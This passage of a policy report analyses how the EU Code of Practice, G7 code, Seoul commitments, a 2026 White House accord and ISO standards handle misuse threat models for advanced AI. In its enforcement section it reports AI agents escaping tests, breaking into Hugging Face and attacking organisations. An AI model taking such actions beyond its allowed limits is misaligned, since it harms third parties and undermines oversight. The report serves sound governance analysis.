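*Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the chapter's ten commitments in full. Threat modelling mostly falls under Commitments 2 to 4, in which signatories identify systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. Signatories complete this whole process at least once before putting a model on the market. During development, they also run lighter tests at trigger points they choose themselves, such as a certain amount of training compute.

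### Identifying the risks

The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. This definition leaves out a lot of ordinary crime. The fraud ring described earlier could write its messages with an older model, so a provider could argue that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced ones.

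Under Measure 2.1, each signatory lists the risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, examines their nature and sources, and decides which are systemic. It must also include the four "specified" risks in Appendix 1.4, whatever its own analysis finds. One of these, loss of control, concerns people losing the ability to direct or shut down a model. The other three can all involve misuse.

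| Specified risk | What a model might enable | Actors in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Attacks or accidents, through help with any stage from designing a weapon to using it | "Malicious actors" |
| Cyber offence | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example through automated discovery of software flaws | "Malicious actors" |
| Harmful manipulation | Distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | None |

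For weapons and cyberattacks, the risk includes significantly lowering barriers to entry and significantly increasing the impact attackers achieve. A model that helped only trained virologists could therefore qualify, although it would not have fitted the weapons example in the 2023 US executive order. The Code shares one of the order's weaknesses because it doesn't define "significantly".

The open-ended search for risks can also cover other crimes. Appendix 1.1 gives examples that signatories draw on when they compile their lists of risks, including risks to economic security and risks from child sexual abuse material. A signatory therefore has to consider such harms, but it can conclude that they don't meet the definition of a systemic risk.

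The Code's most useful wording on malicious actors is in Appendix 1.3.3, which lists possible sources of risk. One source is the balance between attack and defence, "including the potential number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors". Under the glossary, anything after "including" is a minimum, so a signatory that examines this balance has to consider all three. However, Measure 2.1 applies the analysis of sources to the search for risks beyond those the Code specifies, and the specified risks are listed automatically. On a strict reading, signatories have to examine the number and motives of attackers when deciding whether fraud is a systemic risk, but not when listing biological weapons.

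### What a scenario has to contain

Measure 2.2 is a single sentence that requires signatories to develop scenarios for each risk they have identified. The scenarios must be "appropriate", including in their number and level of detail. The glossary defines a scenario only as one "in which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise".

The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, which excludes some scenarios. Signatories need the scenarios for their later analysis, so a scenario too vague to analyse would not qualify. "A terrorist uses the model to make a pathogen" is probably too vague, since it gives no steps to trace. But a signatory could defend either one page or a hundred pages as appropriate.

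The measure does not require a list of actors, a chain of tasks, a comparison with existing tools or a time period. It also lets signatories choose whether to describe the most likely case or the worst one. NIST's draft is voluntary, but its four-part threat profile specifies in much more detail what a developer should write down.

Other parts of the chapter partly fill these gaps. Appendix 3.2 requires testers to at least match the "model elicitation capabilities" of the misuse actors relevant to the scenario, meaning their skill at getting the most out of a model with prompts, tools or further training. To do that, a signatory must decide who the actors are. The glossary also describes risk modelling as specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise, so the signatory has to work out the steps during risk modelling at the latest.

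The Code is much more precise about people who might steal a model. Measure 6.1 requires signatories to specify the threat actors that their security should protect against, including insiders and "non-state external threats". The glossary defines the latter as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company.

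The Code has no comparable profile of someone who misuses a model through an ordinary account. A single profile would not suit weapons, hacking and manipulation, which may be why the drafters didn't write one. They could still have required signatories to name the actors in each scenario. Under the current text, a company that plans for a lone novice and one that plans for a state laboratory can both comply, though they could reach very different conclusions about the same model.

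METR offers companies a template with sample scenarios and risk tiers. In the sample tiers for cyber offence, risk becomes unacceptable without adequate safeguards when a model can carry out cyberattacks autonomously. The Code doesn't prescribe this wording, and developers can change it. METR (2025) later revised the template and marked the passages derived from the Code or the AI Act. A template saves a small company a lot of work, but if many companies copy the same scenarios, they may all miss the same threats.

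### From scenario to estimate

The analysis in Commitment 3 has five parts, which can overlap and which signatories may have to repeat.

Under Measure 3.1, signatories gather information that doesn't depend on the model, using methods such as literature reviews, incident databases, expert interviews, forecasts and studies of what other models on the market can do. In a cyber scenario, incident data could show how many attacks already happen, and the market study could show which tasks attackers can already use a model for. This is the closest the chapter comes to asking for a baseline. It does not tell signatories to subtract the harm that would have happened without the model, although "lowering the barriers to entry" makes little sense unless the model is compared to something.

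Measure 3.2 requires evaluations to be at least state of the art and to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Appendix 3 adds details that NIST left to developers. It gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations and requires testing teams to have both technical skill and knowledge of the field. Signatories must also use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or an early search finds nobody qualified. Human uplift studies are only one example of a method, so a signatory could test a scenario about a novice in a laboratory with written questions alone if it could show that this was appropriate and state of the art.

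Under Measure 3.3, signatories model risks using methods that are at least state of the art, building on their risk scenarios and taking account of the information they have gathered. The measure doesn't specify a method. As written, the standard is ambitious, because the glossary defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, but it is hard to apply in a field with few established methods.

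Under Measure 3.4, signatories estimate the probability and severity of harm. They can use numbers or words, and the examples include a score such as "moderate", a combination such as "unlikely" and "high", and a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. A reader who sees only "moderate" can't tell whether it means a likely small harm or an unlikely disaster, or whether another company would use the word in the same way.

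Under Measure 3.5, signatories monitor how the model behaves after release, using sources such as user feedback, malware collections and breaches of their usage rules. They also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already assessed. Evaluators who follow certain rules can publish their findings, and the signatory can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

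The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has encouraged more use of such evidence. It chairs the Signatory Taskforce, which was set up to help companies apply the Code consistently. At the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the Office presented ways to use data on how people use a model in risk assessments, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Companies could use this data to correct a misuse scenario that assumed the wrong actor or step. The data would reveal much less about open-weight models.

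The freedom these measures allow has made results difficult to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk. Providers have also concentrated on models released to the public in the usual way, and have given less consistent attention to other arrangements, such as programmes that give trusted users fuller access. These programmes need their own scenarios, because a criminal who passes as a trusted researcher could face far fewer safeguards than an ordinary customer.

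### What a quantitative answer could look like

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (December 2025), by Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI, shows what a much fuller answer to Measures 2.2, 3.3 and 3.4 could contain. The method has six steps:

1. Define the risk scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without help from AI models.
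4. Choose indicators of what a model can do, such as benchmark scores.
5. Estimate how a model with a particular score would change each quantity.
6. Combine the quantities into an overall risk estimate.

In a companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett and colleagues applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Each scenario specifies who attacks, whom they attack and how. The nine scenarios represent many more possible combinations, so choosing them required judgement. The researchers divided each attack into steps from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and estimated how AI would affect the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage.

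To see how the estimates fit together, suppose a signatory is worried about ransomware groups that attack hospitals. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Quantity | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 40 | 44 |
| Attacks per group each year | 25 | 30 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 25% |
| Chance of then spreading to the important machines | 25% | 40% |
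| Chance of then locking the data and the backups | 40% | 40% |
| Damage per successful attack | €3 million | €3 million |

Without the model, the groups launch 40 × 25 = 1,000 attacks a year. The chance that an attack succeeds is 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 2%, so 20 succeed and cause €60 million of damage. With the model, they launch 1,320 attacks a year, and the chance of success rises to 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 4%. About 53 attacks succeed and cause about €158 million of damage, roughly €98 million a year more than without the model.

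A single figure like this would suggest false precision, so the method uses ranges. If experts think the chance of spreading through the network with the model's help is between 25% and 55%, the added damage ranges from €39 million to €158 million, even with every other figure fixed. Barrett and colleagues combined such uncertainties using Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each quantity and records the total. A company can use the resulting distribution to estimate the chance that damage will exceed a given amount. A signatory could report this result in the most informative of the formats in Measure 3.4.

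This approach fixes a weakness in the UK uplift model described earlier, which held the number of attempts constant. It allows for an AI model attracting new groups and letting existing ones attack more often. Separating the steps also shows where a safeguard would help most. In the example, monitoring for requests about spreading through a network would be more useful than monitoring for those about locking data, since the AI model gives no help with the locking.

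The weakest part of the risk modelling is the link between a benchmark score and a criminal's chance of success. Barrett and colleagues used scores on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, and asked experts in a Delphi study to estimate what each level of performance would mean for real attacks. The researchers also had language models play the part of experts. Nobody has observed the same criminals with and without a model at each score, so these estimates are informed guesses. Language models can produce many estimates quickly, but if they were trained on the same sources, their agreement is weak evidence. A benchmark also stops being useful as an indicator once most new models solve nearly all of it.

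A company doesn't have to use this method to comply with the Code. Its main advantage over a verbal score is that the AI Office could question a particular number, such as the 40 criminal groups, and see how much the conclusion depends on it. The method would work less well for biological weapons, which lack a reliable baseline.

### How much of this public benchmarks cover

Companies often report results on public benchmarks and may find it convenient to use them for the evaluation part of the analysis. In *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), Prandi and colleagues tested how well such benchmarks match the Code. They used a language model to sort nearly 195,000 questions from widely used benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists as sources of systemic risk.

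On average, more than half of the relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as facts. No questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or develop AI autonomously.

The complete gaps therefore concern loss of control more than misuse. The study covered popular general benchmarks, so it doesn't prove that developers lack good tests of hacking or laboratory skills, some of which they keep private. But a signatory can't rely on standard benchmark scores for its evidence about misuse. A benchmark question can match a capability on the Code's list without measuring whether a particular actor could use that capability to complete an attack, because that depends on the scenario, which no public benchmark can supply.

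### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

Under Commitment 4, signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk. For each specified risk, they must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one above the level the model has reached. They then explain how they use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. They leave a safety margin for errors in their tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that stop working.

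This is close to the capability thresholds that the GovAI researchers recommended to NIST. Signatories may build risk estimates into their tiers but don't have to. A company could therefore estimate the harm from a cyber scenario under Measure 3.4 and base its decision mainly on whether the model passed a hacking test. The Code limits this by requiring signatories to consider everything they learned in their analysis when they make the decision, but it does not state how much weight the estimate should carry.

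The Code attaches stricter consequences to the decision than NIST's draft does. Signatories will "only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must take measures such as restricting, withholding or recalling the model, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. But each signatory sets the risk tiers used to judge its own model, so the obligation is only as strict as those tiers.

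Some companies' safety frameworks also have "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover cases in which a company might advance its models' capabilities because competitors have released potentially unsafe systems. According to CADE, the AI Office said at the July 2026 Taskforce meeting that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The warning is sensible because if every company measures its own risk against the least careful competitor, one bad release can lower the standard for all of them.

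Signatories report their reasoning to the AI Office in a Model Report, normally by the time they release the model. The report includes the results of risk modelling, the risk estimates, all relevant test results and a detailed justification for accepting the risks. It must also include any information needed to understand the results, which should normally cover the scenarios, although they are not listed separately. The public may see much less, because signatories publish a summary only if it is necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive details.

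### Why ESM3 probably falls outside the rules

The chapter covers only general-purpose models with systemic risk, so a dangerous specialised model can fall outside it. For example, ESM3, the protein model mentioned earlier, probably doesn't meet the European definition, even if it met the one in the US executive order.

Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. ESM3's training used about 10²⁴ operations, but the model produces protein sequences and structures rather than language, so it would not normally count as general-purpose. Even if it did, the Act would not presume that it poses systemic risk, because the threshold for that presumption is 10²⁵ operations, about ten times what ESM3's training used.

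ESM3 could still arguably count as a general-purpose model, because the test in the guidelines is only indicative and ESM3 can do several different tasks within biology. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when its training used less computing power than the threshold, but only if the model is general-purpose. The Act's definition requires "significant generality", which is hard to find in a model that works only with proteins.

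ESM3 can still matter to a provider that has to follow the chapter. Appendix 1.3.3 lists access to tools, including other AI models, as a possible source of risk. If a chatbot could operate a protein model such as ESM3 for someone who doesn't know how, the chatbot's provider should consider that combination in its scenarios. This doesn't cover experts who use ESM3 directly, and they may be more dangerous than novices who need a chatbot's help.

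A threshold based on computing power can also cover too many models. In a statement that Zacherl also reproduces, the experts who chaired work on the chapter said they had assumed that only about five to 15 providers would have to follow it. They cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it or consider criteria based on capabilities. Such criteria could exclude weaker models, but they would not cover ESM3 unless the definition of a general-purpose model also changed.

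### Who has signed

The European Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list. GovAI notes that the Code still matters to companies that haven't signed, because it informs how the Commission judges their alternative ways of complying.

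More companies have signed the Code than write misuse scenarios. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers that neither develop nor plan to develop a model with systemic risk can choose whether to sign the safety chapter. Several signatories are small or specialised companies, and the chapter's main commitments may never apply to them.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) explains how to interpret Commitment 8 of the chapter and includes a detailed checklist. Under Commitment 8, companies decide who is responsible for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking systemic risk. A similar checklist for Measure 2.2 would be more useful to people who write threat models, since that measure gives them only one sentence to work from.

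### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*. The maximum fine is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

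The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The Office had also set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These could matter a great deal, because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company left an awkward scenario out of its report.

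The first major cases concern AI agents that escaped from tests, not people misusing models. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. In October, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, how they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments as a result, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

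Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. In early December, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

The main legal dispute is whether the Act applies to tests inside a company, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes lawyers contesting the Act's reach on these grounds. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. Article 55 gives the Commission some support, because it covers risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use.

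If the exemption covers everything a provider does before release, the provider may also have no duty under the Act to write scenarios about an employee who misuses an unreleased model or a criminal who steals one. Companies that signed the Code have committed to more, because its measures apply throughout a model's life. But the Code is a way of complying with the Act, and the Commission may find it hard to fine a signatory for something the Act exempts.

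Incident reports could give the Commission better evidence about misuse, including whether a company's scenarios resembled what attackers really did. Under Commitment 9, signatories report the chain of events behind a serious incident and any safeguards that failed. They have two days to make a first report if their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. However, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

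Checking a threat model before any incident is harder. According to Uuk, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers warned in an open letter that the most demanding obligations rely on providers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including evaluation results. In 2025, the experts who chaired the work on the chapter had asked for the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. Verifying a test result mostly requires technical skill and access to the model, but judging whether a company considered the right attackers also requires knowledge of crime, weapons and intelligence that few regulators have.

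## Risk identification in the G7 Code of Conduct and the Seoul commitments

Before the EU Code existed, AI companies had promised governments that they would look for misuse risks. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, published a voluntary code of conduct in October 2023, and companies signed commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Six American companies signed a third text at the White House in September 2026. None of the three explains how to write a misuse threat model. The Seoul commitments come closest, because the signatories promised to state in advance which risks they would refuse to accept.

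### The risks the G7 listed

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions for developers of the most advanced AI. It is part of a package that Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, call the first of its kind agreed by G7 leaders.

Under Action 1, organisations should identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout development, including before release. They should use internal and independent external testers, combine methods such as red-teaming, and test at several points in secure environments. The tests should cover intentional and accidental risks. Organisations "commit to devote attention" to seven kinds of risk "as appropriate", and four of these can involve people misusing a model.

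| Risk | What a system might enable | Actors in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Lower barriers to developing, designing, acquiring or using weapons | "Non-state actors", among others |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Finding and exploiting software flaws, or operational use | None |
| Health and safety | Control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure | None |
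| Democratic values and human rights | Disinformation and harm to privacy | None |

The other three are self-replicating models, harms such as bias to individuals and communities, and events that set off a chain reaction affecting up to a whole city. The last describes the scale of a harm but not its cause, so it could apply to an attack or an accident.

The weapons entry resembles the first example in the US executive order from the same month, but it is not limited to non-experts. The word "including" also allows it to cover states as well as non-state actors. The cyber entry adds that offensive capabilities can also help defenders and "might be appropriate to include in a system". A developer that wants to keep such a capability has to weigh its offensive and defensive uses, and the Code gives no method for doing so.

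Fraud is not on the list, but it falls under a general statement in the Code's introduction that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that "facilitate terrorism, promote criminal misuse", or pose substantial risks to safety and security. Read literally, this statement is stricter than Action 1, which calls for testing and mitigation but does not call for withholding a system. However, almost any capable model will help some criminals a little, and the G7 did not explain how much help amounts to promoting misuse. To apply the rule, a developer would need to estimate the model's marginal risk, which the Code does not mention.

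### Patterns of misuse after release

Under Action 2 of the G7 Code of Conduct, organisations should find and mitigate vulnerabilities after release and, "where appropriate, incidents and patterns of misuse". The G7 encouraged them to keep records of reported incidents and to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, for example through bounties.

Bounties are better for finding vulnerabilities than for finding patterns of misuse. An outside researcher can discover a wording that gets past a model's safeguards, but can't see that 200 new accounts are all asking for similar messages about the same fake investment. Only the company that runs the service can see that, and the Code gives little detail on how the company should look for it. A company that releases open weights may not be able to see how its model is used at all.

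Under Action 4, organisations should share information with other developers and public authorities, including information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. This helps with the related problem of criminals who move to another provider after one bans them.

The Code does not directly connect what a company learns under Action 2 to what it tests under Action 1. Action 5 calls for regularly updated risk management policies, and a sensible company would use its misuse records to update them. NIST's draft makes the connection more explicit by having developers compare their past predictions with what happened.

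### The OECD reporting framework

In the Code, the G7 governments promised to develop monitoring tools in consultation with the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD launched the result, a voluntary questionnaire, in February 2025. It publishes the answers online, so anyone can read how a company claims to follow the Code.

The first of the questionnaire's seven parts deals with identifying and evaluating risks. It asks organisations:

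- how they define and classify AI risks
- how they find vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse
- how they test whether a system is fit to move beyond development
- whether they learn from incident reports, including other organisations' reports
- whether they measure risk in numbers, in words or both
- whether they use independent outside experts

The OECD published the first 20 sets of answers in April 2025. They came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, from Japanese companies such as Fujitsu and NTT, and from several much smaller organisations. The questionnaire has to be general because many of these organisations don't train the most advanced models.

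A company can fully answer these questions about process without describing a threat. Suppose one company writes that it sorts risks into high, medium and low after a review by several departments. Another writes that its most serious category is a model that could help a novice make a known pathogen. Both have explained how they classify risks, but only the second has identified an actor and a harm. A question such as "Which actors did you consider, and which did you leave out?" would have shown whether the first company had considered specific actors.

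The questionnaire is still somewhat useful for threat modelling. Companies answer the same questions in the same order, so omissions are easier to notice, and any false answer is on the public record.

### What the Seoul signatories promised

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, which Britain and South Korea co-hosted. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* names most of them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025, bringing the total to 20.

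Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to explain how the company would assess risks, where it would set its limits, and what it would do if a model came close to them.

Signatories assess the risks of their most advanced models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They consider the model's capabilities, the context in which people will use it, and how well safeguards reduce the risks of foreseeable use and misuse. They also consider test results, including those of outside evaluators and governments where appropriate. Because the commitment refers to "foreseeable" misuse, a company that has never thought about a type of criminal can claim that it didn't foresee what he would do, which makes the duty weakest for the companies that have done the least work.

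Signatories to the Seoul commitments agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. According to the law firm Freshfields, they also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if mitigations could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This promise went further than anything in the G7 Code, and NIST's 2025 draft has no equivalent.

The Seoul commitments let companies base their thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the release setting or other factors, as long as it is possible to tell whether a model has crossed them. This choice can determine whether a company has to add safeguards. Suppose one company requires extra safeguards before releasing a model that can guide a novice through most of the steps in making a pathogen. Another requires them if a model would raise the yearly chance of a successful attack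 by at least one percentage point. Both test similar models, which can guide a novice through most of the steps and would raise the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3% per attempt. With two attempts a year, the yearly chance of a successful attack rises from about 0.2% to 0.6%. That increase of about 0.4 percentage points is below the second company's limit, so only the first company has to add safeguards.

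Signatories also promised to explain how they chose the thresholds and to give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. The request for examples is the closest thing in the three texts to a request for threat scenarios. A good example would identify the attacker and the steps they would take, but the commitments don't require either.

Companies should set thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, and the thresholds should fit international agreements that those governments have joined. For a biological threshold, these would presumably include the Biological Weapons Convention. A company only has to explain how, if at all, it involves academics, civil society and the public, so it could comply by explaining that it doesn't involve them.

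Signatories to the Seoul commitments can withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share more with trusted actors such as their home governments. The first exception makes sense for detailed information on how to make a weapon. The second is harder to defend, because the company itself judges whether its commercial interest outweighs the public benefit.

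The governments of 27 countries also agreed at Seoul to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI helping people build biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Shared thresholds would have limited each company's freedom to set its own. The French summit ended without them, and the companies published frameworks with different limits.

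### How many companies complied

The best evidence on compliance is METR's December 2025 review, which found published safety policies from twelve companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All twelve had signed the commitments at Seoul or joined later, so 60% of the 20 signatories had published a policy ten months after the deadline. IBM, Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu were among the signatories for which METR found no policy.

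This count does not measure the documents' quality. A company can keep its promise to publish a framework but leave out some of the required content, such as the examples of intolerable situations. The most specific thresholds include an actor. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for instance, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Any threshold for considering a state programme would have to appear elsewhere in the framework.

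A company may also have had a reason for missing the deadline, because the commitments apply only to models that match the most advanced ones, and some signatories no longer trained such models. Nobody was responsible for deciding which companies this excused.

By 2026, several signatories had a legal reason to keep a framework. The EU Code requires its signatories with a systemic-risk model to write one and give it to the AI Office. Mistral, which was missing from METR's count, has signed that Code, but it may not have to publish the whole framework. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.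 A signatory covered by neither the EU Code nor SB 53 still risks only embarrassment if it doesn't keep a framework.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord has one page of text and one page of signatures.

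The accord has four layers (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Companies should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. Misuse comes up only in the first layer, the internal controls. These should track what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developer intends, both in training and in use, and should cover risks including cyber, biological and chemical threats. Companies should also prevent their models from breaking into systems when nobody intended it, but this concerns models acting on their own rather than misuse.

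Mascellino's account of the accord does not mention who might attack, what steps they would take, or how much risk is too much. All six companies had already made the Seoul commitments, so the accord commits them to less on thresholds than they had promised two years earlier. Its main addition is the outside auditor. At Seoul, the companies had agreed only to consider the results of external evaluations as appropriate and to explain how outsiders were involved.

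Without a prescribed threat model, an auditor can still test whether a company's controls work as designed, for example whether they catch novices who ask about pathogens. But the auditor might never ask why the company ignored misuse by experienced scientists or its own employees, because the accord calls for an assessment of whether the controls work, not whether they address the right threats.

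Standards could fill this gap. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have until 31 December to hire their auditors and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. If the standards include a minimum list of actors and scenarios, the auditors can check a company's choices against it.

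The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text leaves open turning its steps into law later, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion". He also called the accord only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

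### Would companies have done this anyway?

The publication dates are the best evidence that the Seoul commitments made a difference. Only three of the twelve companies had published a framework before the summit: Anthropic and OpenAI in 2023, and Google DeepMind a few days before it began. The other nine published later, and several of them, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, did so in the last days before the French summit. Those companies have different products and different views on regulation, so it is hard to see why they would all have published in the same fortnight without a shared deadline.

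The three early frameworks, however, show that leading developers were willing to write them without a summit. Companies also had other reasons to write them. The EU had agreed on the main terms of the AI Act by the end of 2023, and large developers could expect to need a risk management process to comply. Some of the promises were not new either. In *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, the developer Inflection AI praised the G7 for building on commitments that companies had made at the White House in July 2023. Similarly, Deutscher (2026) observes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies had already adopted several of the 2026 accord's practices.

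Both arguments are partly right, because they apply to different companies. The Seoul commitments probably changed little at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. For companies that published safety frameworks later, the commitments probably determined when they published and perhaps whether they did. It is harder to attribute any particular change to the G7 Code, because it set no deadline and did not call for any specific document that outsiders could look for.

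The effect on the threat models was smaller. To publish a threshold for biological weapons, a company had to consider what kind of help would be dangerous, and often who would receive it. But it could choose a novice, an expert or no particular user, and neither the other signatories nor the governments at Seoul had agreed on any basis for judging that choice.

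## Intentional misuse in ISO/IEC and European risk management standards

Technical standards could give companies the common list of attackers that the G7 Code and the Seoul commitments lack. But the main AI risk standards are based on the concept of misuse used in product safety, which usually deals with careless customers rather than criminals.

### Misuse as a product-safety idea

In product safety, "reasonably foreseeable misuse" means using a product in a way that the manufacturer didn't intend but could have predicted from normal human behaviour. For example, people stand on the top step of a ladder, and factory workers remove machine guards that slow them down. The manufacturer has to consider such behaviour even if the instructions forbid it.

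ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, advises standards committees on how to cover safety. In its approach, designers start from the intended use and the foreseeable misuse, list the hazards, estimate the risks and reduce them to a tolerable level. European machinery law is similar. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, from KAN, the German commission on workplace safety and standards, explains that machinery manufacturers must consider faults and people's expected behaviour as well as the intended use.

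The entry for *reasonably foreseeable misuse* in the online glossary of Serbia's standards institute (ISS) covers the predictable behaviour of lay and professional users, with a note that misuse "can be intentional or unintentional". For example, a worker who removes a machine's guard to finish a job sooner misuses the machine intentionally but does not mean to hurt anyone.

Medical-device standards distinguish reasonably foreseeable misuse from more extreme "abnormal use". The Johner Institute, a consultancy, explains that manufacturers must document reasonably foreseeable misuse under ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. Abnormal use includes sabotage, gross negligence and deliberate disregard of safety information, for example when a hospital technician disables the alarms on a respirator. Its definition depends partly on whether the manufacturer can control the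 behaviour, a condition the Johner Institute found puzzling.

The idea of foreseeable misuse does not fit determined attackers well. Manufacturers predict misuse from what large numbers of people do with a product, but an attacker looks for something nobody predicted. Warnings help people who want to avoid an accident, but they can also show an attacker where a product is weak.

An attacker may stay within a system's intended use. A fraudster who asks a chatbot for a friendly message is using it much as its developer intended, and only his purpose is criminal. Guidance for standards writers on the website of the Czech standards office, ÚNMZ, includes a category of "other expected use", which goes beyond the manufacturer's description but doesn't count as misuse. A general chatbot has a very large number of such uses.

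### What the ISO/IEC standards for AI require

ISO and IEC have published three standards that a developer might use to assess misuse. They sell the full texts, so public discussion relies mostly on official summaries, contents pages and commentary.

| Standard | Type | What the organisation identifies | Malicious users | Actor, pathway and likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894, on risk management | Guidance | Assets, sources of risk, possible events, existing controls and consequences | Mainly as attackers on the AI system | Likelihood, but no attacker profile or chain of tasks |
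| ISO/IEC 42001, on management systems | Requirements for those who claim conformance | Risks to the organisation's aims for AI, and effects on people and society | Only as part of "foreseeable misuse" | Realistic likelihood where applicable, but no profile or chain |
| ISO/IEC 42005, on impact assessment | Guidance | Intended uses, foreseeable misuse, benefits and harms | Only as part of foreseeable misuse | The people affected, but no profile of the attacker |

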